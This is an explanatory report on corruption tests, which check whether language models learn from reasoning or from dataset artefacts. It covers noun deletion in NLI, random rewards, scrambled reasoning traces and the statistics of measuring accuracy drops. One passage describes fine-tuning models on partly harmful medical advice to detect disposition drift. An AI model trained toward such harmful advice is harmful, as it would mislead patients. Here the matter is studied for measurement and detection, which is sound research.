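# Training-data corruption as a test of whether language models learn from reasoning or from artefacts

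## What is a corruption test, and what is it meant to detect?

In a corruption test, researchers deliberately damage a language model's training or test data and compare its accuracy with the accuracy it reaches on intact data. The purpose is to find out what a good score depends on. If researchers remove the meaning, the correct answers or the reasoning steps and the score barely changes, the model evidently could do without them, and something else must explain the score.

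Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *NLI Data Sanity Check* on BERT, a language model from Google. BERT's task was to label pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers then deleted every noun. One pair now read "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a", and BERT labelled it a contradiction, as the original pair had been. Another read "The, or Where the?" and "The of saving", and BERT correctly labelled it an implication. BERT was right on about 70% of all the pairs without nouns, compared with 84% of the intact pairs and 33% for blind guessing.

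A careful reader could also get the first pair right, because "not all" clashes with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. The second pair gives a reader no such clue. BERT may have guessed that label by chance, but chance can't explain the 70%, so what remained of the sentences must carry a good deal of information about the labels. That information could be a remnant of the meaning or a quirk of the dataset.

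### Basic terms

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce or classify text. It contains a neural network with a very large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts to reduce the model's errors. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which developers train the model on an enormous quantity of general text. They pretrained BERT to fill in masked words and to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source document. Most later models are trained to predict the next word. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The noun experiment used MNLI for fine-tuning, a dataset of 433,000 human-written sentence pairs.

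A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. Accuracy is the share of those problems that a model gets right, and the chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give. The chance level is a third when there are three equally common labels, but close to zero when the problems are competition problems whose answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999. A score of 40% is therefore only slightly above chance on the three-label benchmark but far above it on the competition problems.

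The task in the noun experiment is natural language inference (NLI), which means determining how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first, the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the example given to the people who wrote the sentences for SNLI, an older NLI dataset. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field."

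- Entailment means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral means that it might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction means that it is definitely not true: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Newer models often write out intermediate text before they answer, called a reasoning trace or, in many papers, a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that wrote no trace answered "sugar cube". A model that wrote one went through the riddle line by line, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared them, and answered with the coffee bean.

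Much of the recent progress on such problems has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer and typically nothing else, and training adjusts the weights to make outputs that end in a correct answer more likely. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a faulty trace that happens to end in the right answer receives the same reward as a sound one. This leaves room for doubt about how much the content of a trace matters, and corruption tests are one way to settle it.

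### Learning from reasoning and learning from artefacts

Neither "learning from reasoning" nor "learning from artefacts" has a standard definition, so this report uses working ones. A model learns from reasoning to the extent that its accuracy comes from the relations that make an answer correct. In NLI, these are the relations between the meanings of the two sentences, and in mathematics, they are the steps that lead from the problem to the solution. If those relations changed, the model's answers would change too. A model learns from artefacts to the extent that its accuracy comes from regularities in the dataset that predict the right answer without the skill the dataset is meant to test. For example, a model that labels every hypothesis containing "nobody" as a contradiction will score well on a dataset where the word appears mostly in contradictions, even if the model ignores the premise.

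"Learning from reasoning" has a second sense when the training data includes reasoning traces. In this sense, the model improves because the steps it trains on are correct for their problems. A model might improve after training on nonsensical steps and still reason in the first sense, because it acquired that ability during pretraining. An experiment on the training data directly tests what the model needed to learn from, but gives only indirect evidence about how it works out an answer.

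Artefacts are easier to define, and *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a statistical definition. It assumes that in a true test of language understanding, no single word should help predict the label by itself, so the examples containing a given word should be split equally among the labels. A word is an artefact if the observed split differs from this by more than chance would explain.

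Their account of how artefacts arise takes only a line of algebra. Suppose that someone is collecting film reviews from a balanced supply, in which half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive and half negative. The collector finds "amazing" odd in a negative review and throws such a review away with probability *r*. All the positive ones stay, and a fraction 1 − *r* of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among those that contain the word is then

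1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With no bias this is one half. If the collector discards every second case, it is two thirds. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the share where it is, and only makes it easier to detect. The test statistic is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*),

where *p̂* is the observed share of the label, *p*₀ the share without bias and *n* the number of times the word occurs. Take an NLI dataset, where *p*₀ is a third, and a word that goes with "neutral" 40% of the time. If the word occurs 180 times, *z* is 1.9, which is unremarkable when one is testing thousands of words. If it occurs 1,800 times, *z* is 6, enough to pass even the strict threshold that Gardner and colleagues set for the 28,000 words of SNLI. Common words with a slight tilt can thus be artefacts as surely as rare words with a strong one. In SNLI "for" and "to" had the highest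 *z* for the neutral label.

This definition rests on a strong assumption. Real reviews that contain "amazing" do tend to be positive, and Gardner and colleagues grant that a program for sorting reviews should use that fact. They object only when the aim is to measure how well a machine handles meaning. Gururangan and colleagues make a related point about "animal", which is common in entailed hypotheses. A dog is an animal, so the inference is sound and no single example is wrong. The fault lies in how the examples are distributed. Whether a cue counts as an artefact therefore depends on what the benchmark is for.

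A model can use both reasoning and artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis had labelled each pair correctly. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The gap suggests that the model relied heavily on artefacts. But 72.7% is more than twice the chance level on pairs where the known shortcut fails, so the model had probably also learned something about how the sentences relate, though subtler artefacts may account for part of that score.

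A corruption test that rules out reasoning does not show that a model relied on artefacts, because a good score can have other explanations. Talman and colleagues suggest that BERT coped with missing nouns partly because its pretraining had given it practice at filling gaps. This is general knowledge of English, rather than a quirk of MNLI or an inference from the sentences as given. A model may also reproduce memorised answers if the benchmark's problems were in its pretraining text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers this as its hypothesis for why some models improve under meaningless rewards.

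### Where the method comes from

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1930s, Ronald Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman developed permutation tests, in which the data are shuffled many times to break any real connection, and the real result is compared with the results that come up by chance. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studied the version for programs that sort things into classes. This version shuffles the labels to test whether the program had found real structure, and computational biologists were already using it widely.

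Chemists needed this kind of test because they often predict the activity of a few dozen compounds from hundreds or thousands of numerical descriptors, and with so many, some will fit by accident. They have two standard controls. One, called *y*-scrambling, assigns the measured activities to the wrong compounds, and the other replaces the descriptors with random numbers. Lipiński and Szurmak (2017), in *SCRAMBLE'N'GAMBLE*, applied both to a standard set of 21 steroids. Their ten best models accounted for 76% to 81% of the variation in how strongly the steroids bind to a blood protein, which some chemists would accept. The best models they could build on random numbers averaged about 67%, but they estimated the 99th percentile for such models at above 82%, higher than any of the real models. The real models also predicted poorly on steroids outside the set.

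The choice of control also matters. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) reports that random descriptors produce a better accidental fit than scrambled activities do, because real descriptors overlap and offer fewer independent chances of a lucky match. It recommends comparing a model with both controls.

UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019) recounts a case in which machine learning researchers took up the practice. Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser took a published algorithm that predicted the outcomes of chemical reactions, replaced its chemical features with random numbers, and got nearly the same predictions. Keiser concluded that the features might well matter to the reactions, but that the study had failed to prove it. Chuang and Keiser went on to argue in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* that such checks should be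 a routine part of research.

In 2018, language researchers found a similar problem in their own data. For the SNLI and MNLI datasets, people had read a premise and written one hypothesis for each label. People who do this hundreds of times develop habits. To contradict a premise, they add "no" or "nobody", or say that someone is sleeping and so not doing what the premise describes. To write an entailment, they replace "dog" with "animal", as the official example did. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) introduced the term "give-away words" for the words these habits produce, and Gururangan and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could label about two thirds of SNLI from the hypothesis alone. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) also found give-away words in NLI data written by language models, including a capitalized "There" as a sign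 of entailment.

In 2021, Talman and colleagues turned these findings into an explicit procedure and recommended that anyone who builds an NLI dataset run it along with three older checks. They used it to judge the dataset. They took high accuracy on damaged sentences as a sign that the data probably contained artefacts, and a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the dataset posed a proper challenge.

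Since 2025, researchers have applied the method to how models learn to solve problems. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave random rewards during RLVR and found that one model improved at mathematics almost as much as it did with correct rewards. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, put random digits into reasoning traces or shuffled their steps before fine-tuning a model on them. Valmeekam and colleagues paired each problem with the trace from a different problem. Researchers still disagree about what such results mean. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations for the random-reward result and describes the question as open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) deliberately uses random rewards to measure how much a model can achieve when the reward carries no information about correctness.

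### What researchers corrupt

The experiments corrupt one of four things, and each can be corrupted either in the training data or in the model's input at test time.

| What they damage | In training | At the test |
|---|---|---|
| The words | Delete the nouns from the sentences the model learns from | Delete the nouns from the sentences it has to label |
| Parts of the problem | Train on hypotheses without their premises | Show the answer options without the question |
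| Answers or rewards | Attach wrong answers, or reward attempts at random | Put wrong answers into the worked examples in the prompt |
| Reasoning steps | Change digits, shuffle steps or swap traces between problems | Alter the trace before the model gives its answer |

Corrupting the training data tests what a model needs in order to learn, while corrupting the test data tests what a trained model uses to answer. The results can differ a good deal. If BERT is fine-tuned on sentences without nouns and then tested on whole sentences, it can still use what it learned about nouns in pretraining. If it is fine-tuned on whole sentences and then tested on sentences without nouns, its fine-tuning has not prepared it for such text, and part of any fall in accuracy may be due to the unfamiliarity of the text alone. Talman and colleagues also corrupted both sets at once, which removes the mismatch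 but lets the model learn whichever cues survive the corruption.

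## How is the test set up, and how large a drop should be expected?

Training data and test data can each be intact or corrupted, which makes four combinations. Talman and colleagues tested all four with BERT, corrupting MNLI by deleting its nouns.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT's accuracy | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact sentences | Intact sentences | 83.7% | The starting point |
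| Intact sentences | No nouns | 69.8% | What the clean model relies on, mixed with the effect of unfamiliar input |
| No nouns | Intact sentences | 80.7% | What a model can learn from the damaged data |
| No nouns | No nouns | 73.4% | How much the damaged sentences still reveal about the labels |

The same deletion lowered BERT's score by 3, 10 or 14 points, depending on where the researchers made it. Two teams could therefore correctly report very different drops for the same model and the same damage.

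Part of the 14-point drop may come from the mismatch between training and test data, known as distribution shift. When Talman and colleagues corrupted both the training and test data, the drop was smaller, at 10 points. This surprised them, and they took it as a sign that BERT relied on artefacts even more in that setting. That may be true of the newly fine-tuned model, but it is weak evidence about the original one, as a made-up dataset illustrates.

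### A worked example

Suppose a dataset consists of sentence pairs with two equally common labels, entailment and contradiction. The relation between the two sentences always determines the label. The second sentence also contains a cue word that agrees with the label 80% of the time.

We can now exchange the second sentences among pairs that have the same label. Each second sentence keeps its label, and therefore its cue, but no longer has anything to do with the sentence before it. Ojala and Garriga use the same principle in the second of their two permutation tests. They shuffle each feature among examples of the same class to find out whether a classifier exploits the connections between features.

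| Model | Intact test | Corrupted test |
|---|---|---|
| Relation-user, trained on clean data | 100% | 50% |
| Cue-user, trained on clean data | 80% | 80% |
| Relation-user that falls back on the cue | 100% | 80% |
| Any model retrained on corrupted data | 80% | 80% |

A model that uses the relation can only guess on the corrupted pairs, because the relation is gone, while a model that uses cues performs as well as before. Corrupting only the test set therefore separates the two very clearly.

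A model retrained from scratch on the corrupted pairs can learn only the cue, so it reaches 80% whether or not the original model used the relation. That score measures only what the corruption left in the dataset.

The model with the fallback is harder to interpret because it never uses the cue on intact pairs but still gets 80% of the corrupted pairs right. A good score on corrupted input shows that the surviving cues were enough to reach that score, but not that the model also used them on intact input.

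The example also shows roughly how large a drop to expect. Nothing in the corrupted pairs supports an accuracy above 80%, so a model that scored 100% should lose at least 20 points, and 50 if it has no fallback. If it lost only 5, the corruption must have left more usable information than the experimenter thought. With real data, nobody knows in advance how strong the surviving cues are, but retraining a model on the corrupted data and testing it on the same kind of data gives an estimate. For MNLI without nouns, the retrained model's accuracy was 73.4%. BERT trained on clean data scored 69.8% without training on such sentences, so it was already using most of what BERT could learn to use in them.

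### Remove and retrain

The standard argument for retraining comes from research on image classifiers. Various methods are meant to show which pixels a classifier relies on, and people used to check them by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that images with deleted pixels are unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy might fall because useful information is missing or because the images are unfamiliar.

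In their alternative, called "remove and retrain", Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels of every training and test image by supposed importance and replaced the top share with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They trained five networks for each setting because results vary by chance between training runs.

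The most useful result here comes from their control condition, in which they chose the pixels to replace at random. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network trained on intact images scored 76.7%. With 90% of the pixels replaced, a network without retraining scored 0.5%, while retrained networks averaged 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, but anyone who had run only the test without retraining might have concluded that nearly all of it was gone.

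Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost on ImageNet, but fewer than 4 of the 14 points BERT lost when the nouns were removed. Unfamiliarity therefore probably explains only a small part of BERT's drop. Its effect depends on the model and the kind of damage, so it needs to be measured each time.

Hooker and colleagues trained from random weights, whereas BERT had already been pretrained on intact text. In the made-up dataset, a model retrained on corrupted pairs scores 80% on both tests. BERT, fine-tuned without nouns, scored 7 points higher on intact sentences than on sentences without nouns, most likely because it retained what it had learned about nouns in pretraining. "Trained on corrupted data" therefore describes a pretrained language model less accurately than a network trained from scratch.

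Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose pixels they ranked, but they argue that the procedure is still meaningful because, if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, those pixels were either useless to the network or redundant, with the same information available elsewhere in the image.

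*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) takes the objection further with a small counterexample. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. One method correctly highlights the pixel that is important to a model, which half the time is the second. Deleting the highlighted pixel therefore leaves the label readable in half of the cases. Another method always highlights the first pixel. Deleting that pixel always makes the label unreadable, so retrained accuracy drops to chance and this method gets the better score, although its highlights contain no information about the model.

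The effect also appears with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the highlighting maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet in 76 of 81 comparisons the blurred maps led to lower accuracy after retraining and so scored better on the test. Blurring merges scattered pixels into patches, and removing a patch removes more of the picture's content than removing scattered pixels does.

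### The floor and the retained share

A drop in points is hard to judge without knowing how far accuracy could have fallen. In the made-up dataset, 80% looks close to 100%, but guessing already gives 50%. A better summary is the retained share, which compares only the parts of the two scores that lie above a floor:

retained share = (corrupted accuracy − floor) / (clean accuracy − floor).

The floor is the accuracy a model can reach without the ability being tested. If the floor is guessing, models retrained on the corrupted pairs retain (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 60%, of the accuracy above the floor that a model using the relation achieves. For BERT on data with the nouns removed, where the floor is one third, the retained share is 94% when only the training data is corrupted, 79% when both the training and test data are corrupted, and 72% when only the test data is corrupted.

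The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, especially when the model was already fairly good before fine-tuning. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of mathematics problems before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning separate copies raises this to 60% with sound reasoning traces, 55% with scrambled traces, and 52% with final answers alone.

| Floor | Calculation | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (0%) | 55 / 60 | 92% |
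| The model before fine-tuning (40%) | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| The model fine-tuned on answers alone (52%) | 3 / 8 | 38% |

All three figures are correct, but the last is the best for judging whether the content of the traces matters, because fine-tuning without any traces can still teach a model a good deal, such as the format of the answers. Scrambling the traces removes most of what they contribute above the 52% floor, even though scrambled traces look almost as good as sound ones when the floor is set at zero.

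The third calculation is also the most sensitive to error, because it divides one small difference by another. If the 55% were off by two points, the first share would change by about 3 percentage points and the third by 25. The test therefore needs to be much larger when the gain over the floor is small.

Models with the same initial score can differ in how much they improve with training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao and colleagues took two saved versions of the language model OLMo that each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, and trained both with the same reinforcement learning and correct rewards. The best run from one version reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. Clean and corrupted training runs should therefore start from the same saved version of the model.

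### Increasing the dose

Testing at a single level of corruption can mislead even with the right floor. If the experimenter corrupts only some of the test pairs, the relation-user from the earlier example scores 100% on the intact pairs and 50% on the corrupted ones. When 40% of the pairs are corrupted, it scores 80% overall, the same as the cue-user. Testing at several levels distinguishes the two models, because the relation-user's score falls steadily as more pairs are corrupted while the cue-user's stays at 80%.

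Redundancy is another reason to use several doses. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, of which only 4 carried information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. The accuracy of the retrained models stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone, then began to fall. Real data often contains several copies of the same clue, so accuracy may hold until the last copy is removed. In that case, an experimenter who stops at half the dose would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the removed material was irrelevant.

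The shape of the damage matters as well as the amount. Song and colleagues removed equal areas from bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, and retrained a network each time.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

"90% corrupted" therefore means little by itself. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a scattered tenth of them still gives a rough picture of the whole bird, whereas corrupting a large rectangle usually removes the bird. Text is redundant too, and there is no reason to expect deleting every tenth word to do the same harm as deleting a tenth of the text in one piece.

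Testing several levels of corruption also shows how sensitive the measurement is. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. One model that reasons before answering behaved like a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached three quarters, and it changed clearly only at 90%, so a test at 50% would have found no change. With its reasoning switched off, the same model shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

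### Usable information

Accuracy counts a barely preferred answer the same as a certain one, and its baseline depends on how often each label occurs. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that avoids both problems.

Their starting point is an encrypted message. In classical information theory it contains as much information about its subject as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For an ordinary reader or a language model it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a family of models, written V, such as all the models that fine-tuning can make out of BERT. The usable information that an input X contains about a label Y is

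I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Both terms on the right are averages of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability a model gives to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average any model in the family can reach without seeing the input, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with the input. The difference measures, in bits, how much the input helps predict the label. If the input is unrelated to the label, the difference is at its floor of zero, however common each label is.

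In the made-up dataset, a model without input gives each label a probability of one half, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. The relation removes all uncertainty, so the intact pairs contain 1 bit of usable information for a model that can use the relation. The cue leaves an average of 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies 0.28 bits. The retained share is therefore 28% when measured in bits, compared with 60% when measured in accuracy. The share is lower in bits because a cue that is wrong one time in five leaves a lot of doubt about each case, which accuracy does not measure.

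Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) apply the measure to corrupted inputs in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. To estimate I_V(τ(X) → Y), where τ is a transformation such as shuffling the words, they fine-tune one model on the transformed inputs and another on empty strings with the same labels. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label on held-out examples.

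They report the results for BERT on SNLI separately for each label. Averaged over the three labels, they are as follows.

| What BERT receives | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Both sentences, intact | 1.19 bits |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.11 bits |
| The hypothesis alone | 0.57 bits |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.30 bits |
| The premise alone | 0.00 bits |

SNLI has three equally common labels, so the input can provide at most 1.58 bits of information about the label. Shuffling the words preserves 94% of the information BERT can use in the intact premise-hypothesis pairs, and removing the premise preserves 48%. The premise alone provides none, as one would hope, because SNLI pairs each premise with one hypothesis for each label.

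The method requires training and test data from the same distribution, so it corresponds to damaging both sets. It measures how much usable information the data holds for a given kind of model, and it has the same limitation as all retraining. But it can detect changes that accuracy misses. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for too long, usable information fell to its lowest level while test accuracy had declined only slightly, because the models became unsure of the right labels well before they began to choose wrong ones.

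Transforming data can increase its usable information, as decryption does, so a retained share above 100% is not necessarily a mistake. The method also needs a fixed set of labels with a probability for each. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave its extension to open-ended text for future work, so accuracy remains the practical measure for models that write out solutions.

### How much of the drop could be chance?

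Two runs of the same experiment rarely give the same score, even without corruption. Kaplan therefore begins with a null test, comparing two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be zero, and its scatter shows how noisy the measurement is. The equivalent for corrupted training data is to train the model on clean data several times with different random seeds and measure how much the scores vary.

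Part of the noise comes from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give the usual 95% interval. The formula for the difference between two scores A and B is

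√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the scores on individual questions. It is zero if the two models answer different sets of questions. It is usually positive if they answer the same set, because some questions are hard for everyone. The table shows what this means for scores near 50%.

| | 30 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 9.1 points | 1.6 points |
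| 95% interval for one score | ± 18 points | ± 3.1 points |
| 95% interval for a drop, different questions | ± 25 points | ± 4.4 points |
| 95% interval for a drop, same questions, *r* = 0.5 | ± 18 points | ± 3.1 points |

With 30 questions, a drop of 15 points could easily be due to chance. Comparing the clean and corrupted conditions question by question reduces this noise, and corruption tests nearly always allow it. Asking each question several times and averaging the results also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a single score of 50% has a standard error of 4 points. Using both methods reduces the standard error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

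Repeating the same questions, however, is no substitute for adding new ones. If 30 questions are asked 32 times each, treating the 960 answers as independent makes the result look far more precise than it is. The same problem arises when several damaged versions of one original, or several questions about one passage, are treated as independent. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

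A permutation test handles a different problem, namely whether a model has found any real structure at all. If the experimenter trains *m* models on shuffled labels and *b* of them do at least as well as the real one, the *p*-value is

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

Many people use *b*/*m* instead, which is wrong because it can give a *p*-value of zero. As Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, if the labels mean nothing, the real run is one of *m* + 1 interchangeable runs and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore comes first with probability 1/(*m* + 1), which is never zero. In their example, a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, *b*/*m* would give about 30 genes a *p*-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

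This test is expensive for language models, because each permutation requires another training run and, by the formula, it takes at least 19 permutations for *p* to be as low as 0.05. With 4, *p* cannot go below 0.2. Passing the test is also weak evidence of reasoning. In the made-up dataset, a model that uses only the cue would pass easily, since its 80% accuracy is far above the roughly 50% that shuffled labels allow. Exchanging sentences between examples with the same label is a more demanding test, because it leaves the cue in place and breaks only the relation between the sentences.

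A test with few problems can miss a large drop, so a finding of "no significant drop" does not show that the corruption made no difference, though researchers are often tempted to read it that way. Suppose a model solves 18 of 30 problems (60%) before corruption and 15 (50%) afterwards. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of 8 percentage points to a loss of 28. The drop is not significant, yet the true loss could be almost half of the original score. If the same percentages came from 1,000 problems, the interval would run from a loss of 7 points to a loss of 13, and the drop would be clearly significant.

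*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) discusses the same mistake in claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, and notes that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable." The remedy is an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin in advance, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then has to show that the true difference lies inside it. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a loss larger than the margin and one against an equally large gain. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fits within the margin.

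This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that nothing changed, and it requires a minimum number of questions. Under the table's assumptions, with paired questions, the 90% interval is ± 15 points for 30 questions and ± 2.6 points for 1,000, so 30 questions could not establish equivalence within 5 points even if the two scores were identical.

Two results can also differ significantly and still be practically equivalent, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve puzzles in English and in Korean. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages, but all four still counted as equivalent within a margin of 10.

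The conclusion then depends on the margin, which needs its own justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. In a corruption test, the margin should be small compared with the gain above the floor. In the invented mathematics example, sound traces added 8 points beyond what the model learned from the answers alone. With a 10-point margin, scrambled traces would pass a sufficiently large test as equivalent to sound ones even if scrambling had removed the entire gain.

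## What happens when words are deleted or scrambled?

Between 2020 and 2022, several teams established the corruption test as a method by damaging the sentences given to language models, either deleting every word of one kind or shuffling the words. Most of their experiments used BERT or RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained for longer and on more text. Both are much smaller than current models, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but the problems of interpretation remain.

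### Deleting one kind of word

Talman and colleagues automatically tagged every word in MNLI by part of speech and used the tags to make 14 damaged versions of the dataset. Eight versions lacked one class of words, one lacked both nouns and pronouns, and five kept only a few classes, such as nouns and verbs. The model was BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT. It scored 83.74% with intact training and test data.

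Here is how nouns compare with other words. The last column gives the retained share above the chance level of a third.

| Deleted | Words deleted from the test set | Accuracy, training damaged | Accuracy, test damaged | Accuracy, both damaged | Retained share, test damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 81,882 | 80.7% | 69.8% | 73.4% | 72% |
| Verbs | 57,914 | 81.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% | 81% |
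| Adjectives | 23,724 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 82% |
| Adverbs | 17,639 | 80.2% | 72.4% | 75.7% | 78% |
| Determiners ("the", "every") | 32,921 | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 91% |
| Conjunctions | 9,458 | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 98% |
| All but nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 142,135 | 79.8% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| All but nouns and verbs | 183,498 | 71.1% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 39% |

Deleting the adverbs from the test set hurt BERT's performance almost as much as deleting the nouns, although there are less than a quarter as many adverbs. This is probably because taggers of this kind count "not" as an adverb. Negation can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but it is also one of the best-known artefacts in MNLI, so the drop is consistent with BERT either reasoning about meaning or relying on the artefact.

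Talman and colleagues checked two simple explanations for the pattern, the number of words deleted and word overlap. The number of words deleted doesn't seem to explain it, because removing the determiners from the training data took out nearly twice as many words as removing the adverbs but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 3.5. They checked overlap because a model can do fairly well by assuming that a hypothesis is true if it repeats the premise's words. Across the damaged test sets, they found no clear relation between overlap and accuracy. This check is rather coarse, because it compares averages over whole test sets, and BERT could still have used overlap to label individual pairs.

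These are three of the pairs without nouns that BERT labelled correctly.

| Premise | Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| "The intends that with appropriate in developing this." | Contradiction | "The discourages to consult with any." |
| "Like and, warns, and Japanese are joined by yet locked in traditional." | Contradiction | "and Japanese have no between them." |
| "The had been found in a in the." | Neutral | "The that was in the was powdered." |

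Talman and colleagues' argument that inference in such sentences cannot rely on meaning seems too strong. "Intends" conflicts with "discourages", "joined by" conflicts with "have no between them", and the third hypothesis adds a detail that the premise doesn't mention, as neutral hypotheses often do. A patient reader could get all three right, so some of BERT's score on damaged pairs may come from the meaning that remains.

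Accuracy rose in one experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the intact data plus eight damaged copies. Its score on intact sentences went from 83.74% to 84.09%, and from 83.76% to 84.30% on a second test set drawn from other kinds of text. The researchers suggest that removing words acted as regularisation, keeping BERT from relying too heavily on particular details of the training data. That is plausible, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the combined dataset also gave BERT nine times as many training examples.

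### Is a larger drop the sign of a better dataset?

For comparison, Talman and colleagues chose Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset designed to avoid artefacts. ANLI's creators showed people a premise and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. That model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. Talman's team fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on ANLI and three other datasets, then tested it on ANLI.

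| Dataset and model | Intact test | Test without nouns | Drop | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT-base | 83.7% | 69.8% | 13.9 points | 72% |
| ANLI round 1, RoBERTa-large | 73.8% | 43.7% | 30.1 points | 26% |
| ANLI round 2, RoBERTa-large | 48.9% | 36.0% | 12.9 points | 17% |
| ANLI round 3, RoBERTa-large | 44.4% | 32.4% | 12.0 points | None |

Only in round 1 did accuracy drop by more percentage points than on MNLI. But RoBERTa started much closer to chance in rounds 2 and 3, and without nouns it lost nearly all of its above-chance accuracy. Deleting nouns from the training data alone also did more damage than on MNLI. Round 1 accuracy fell to 57.6%, so RoBERTa kept 60% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 94% for BERT on MNLI.

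Some deletions seemed to improve accuracy. It rose by 2.1 points on round 3 when conjunctions were deleted, and slightly on rounds 2 and 3 when pronouns or determiners were deleted. Talman and colleagues suggest that ANLI's premises are so long that removing unimportant words makes the important ones easier to find. Chance is a simpler explanation. These rounds have only 1,000 and 1,200 test pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and 2.1 was the largest gain among 16 comparisons.

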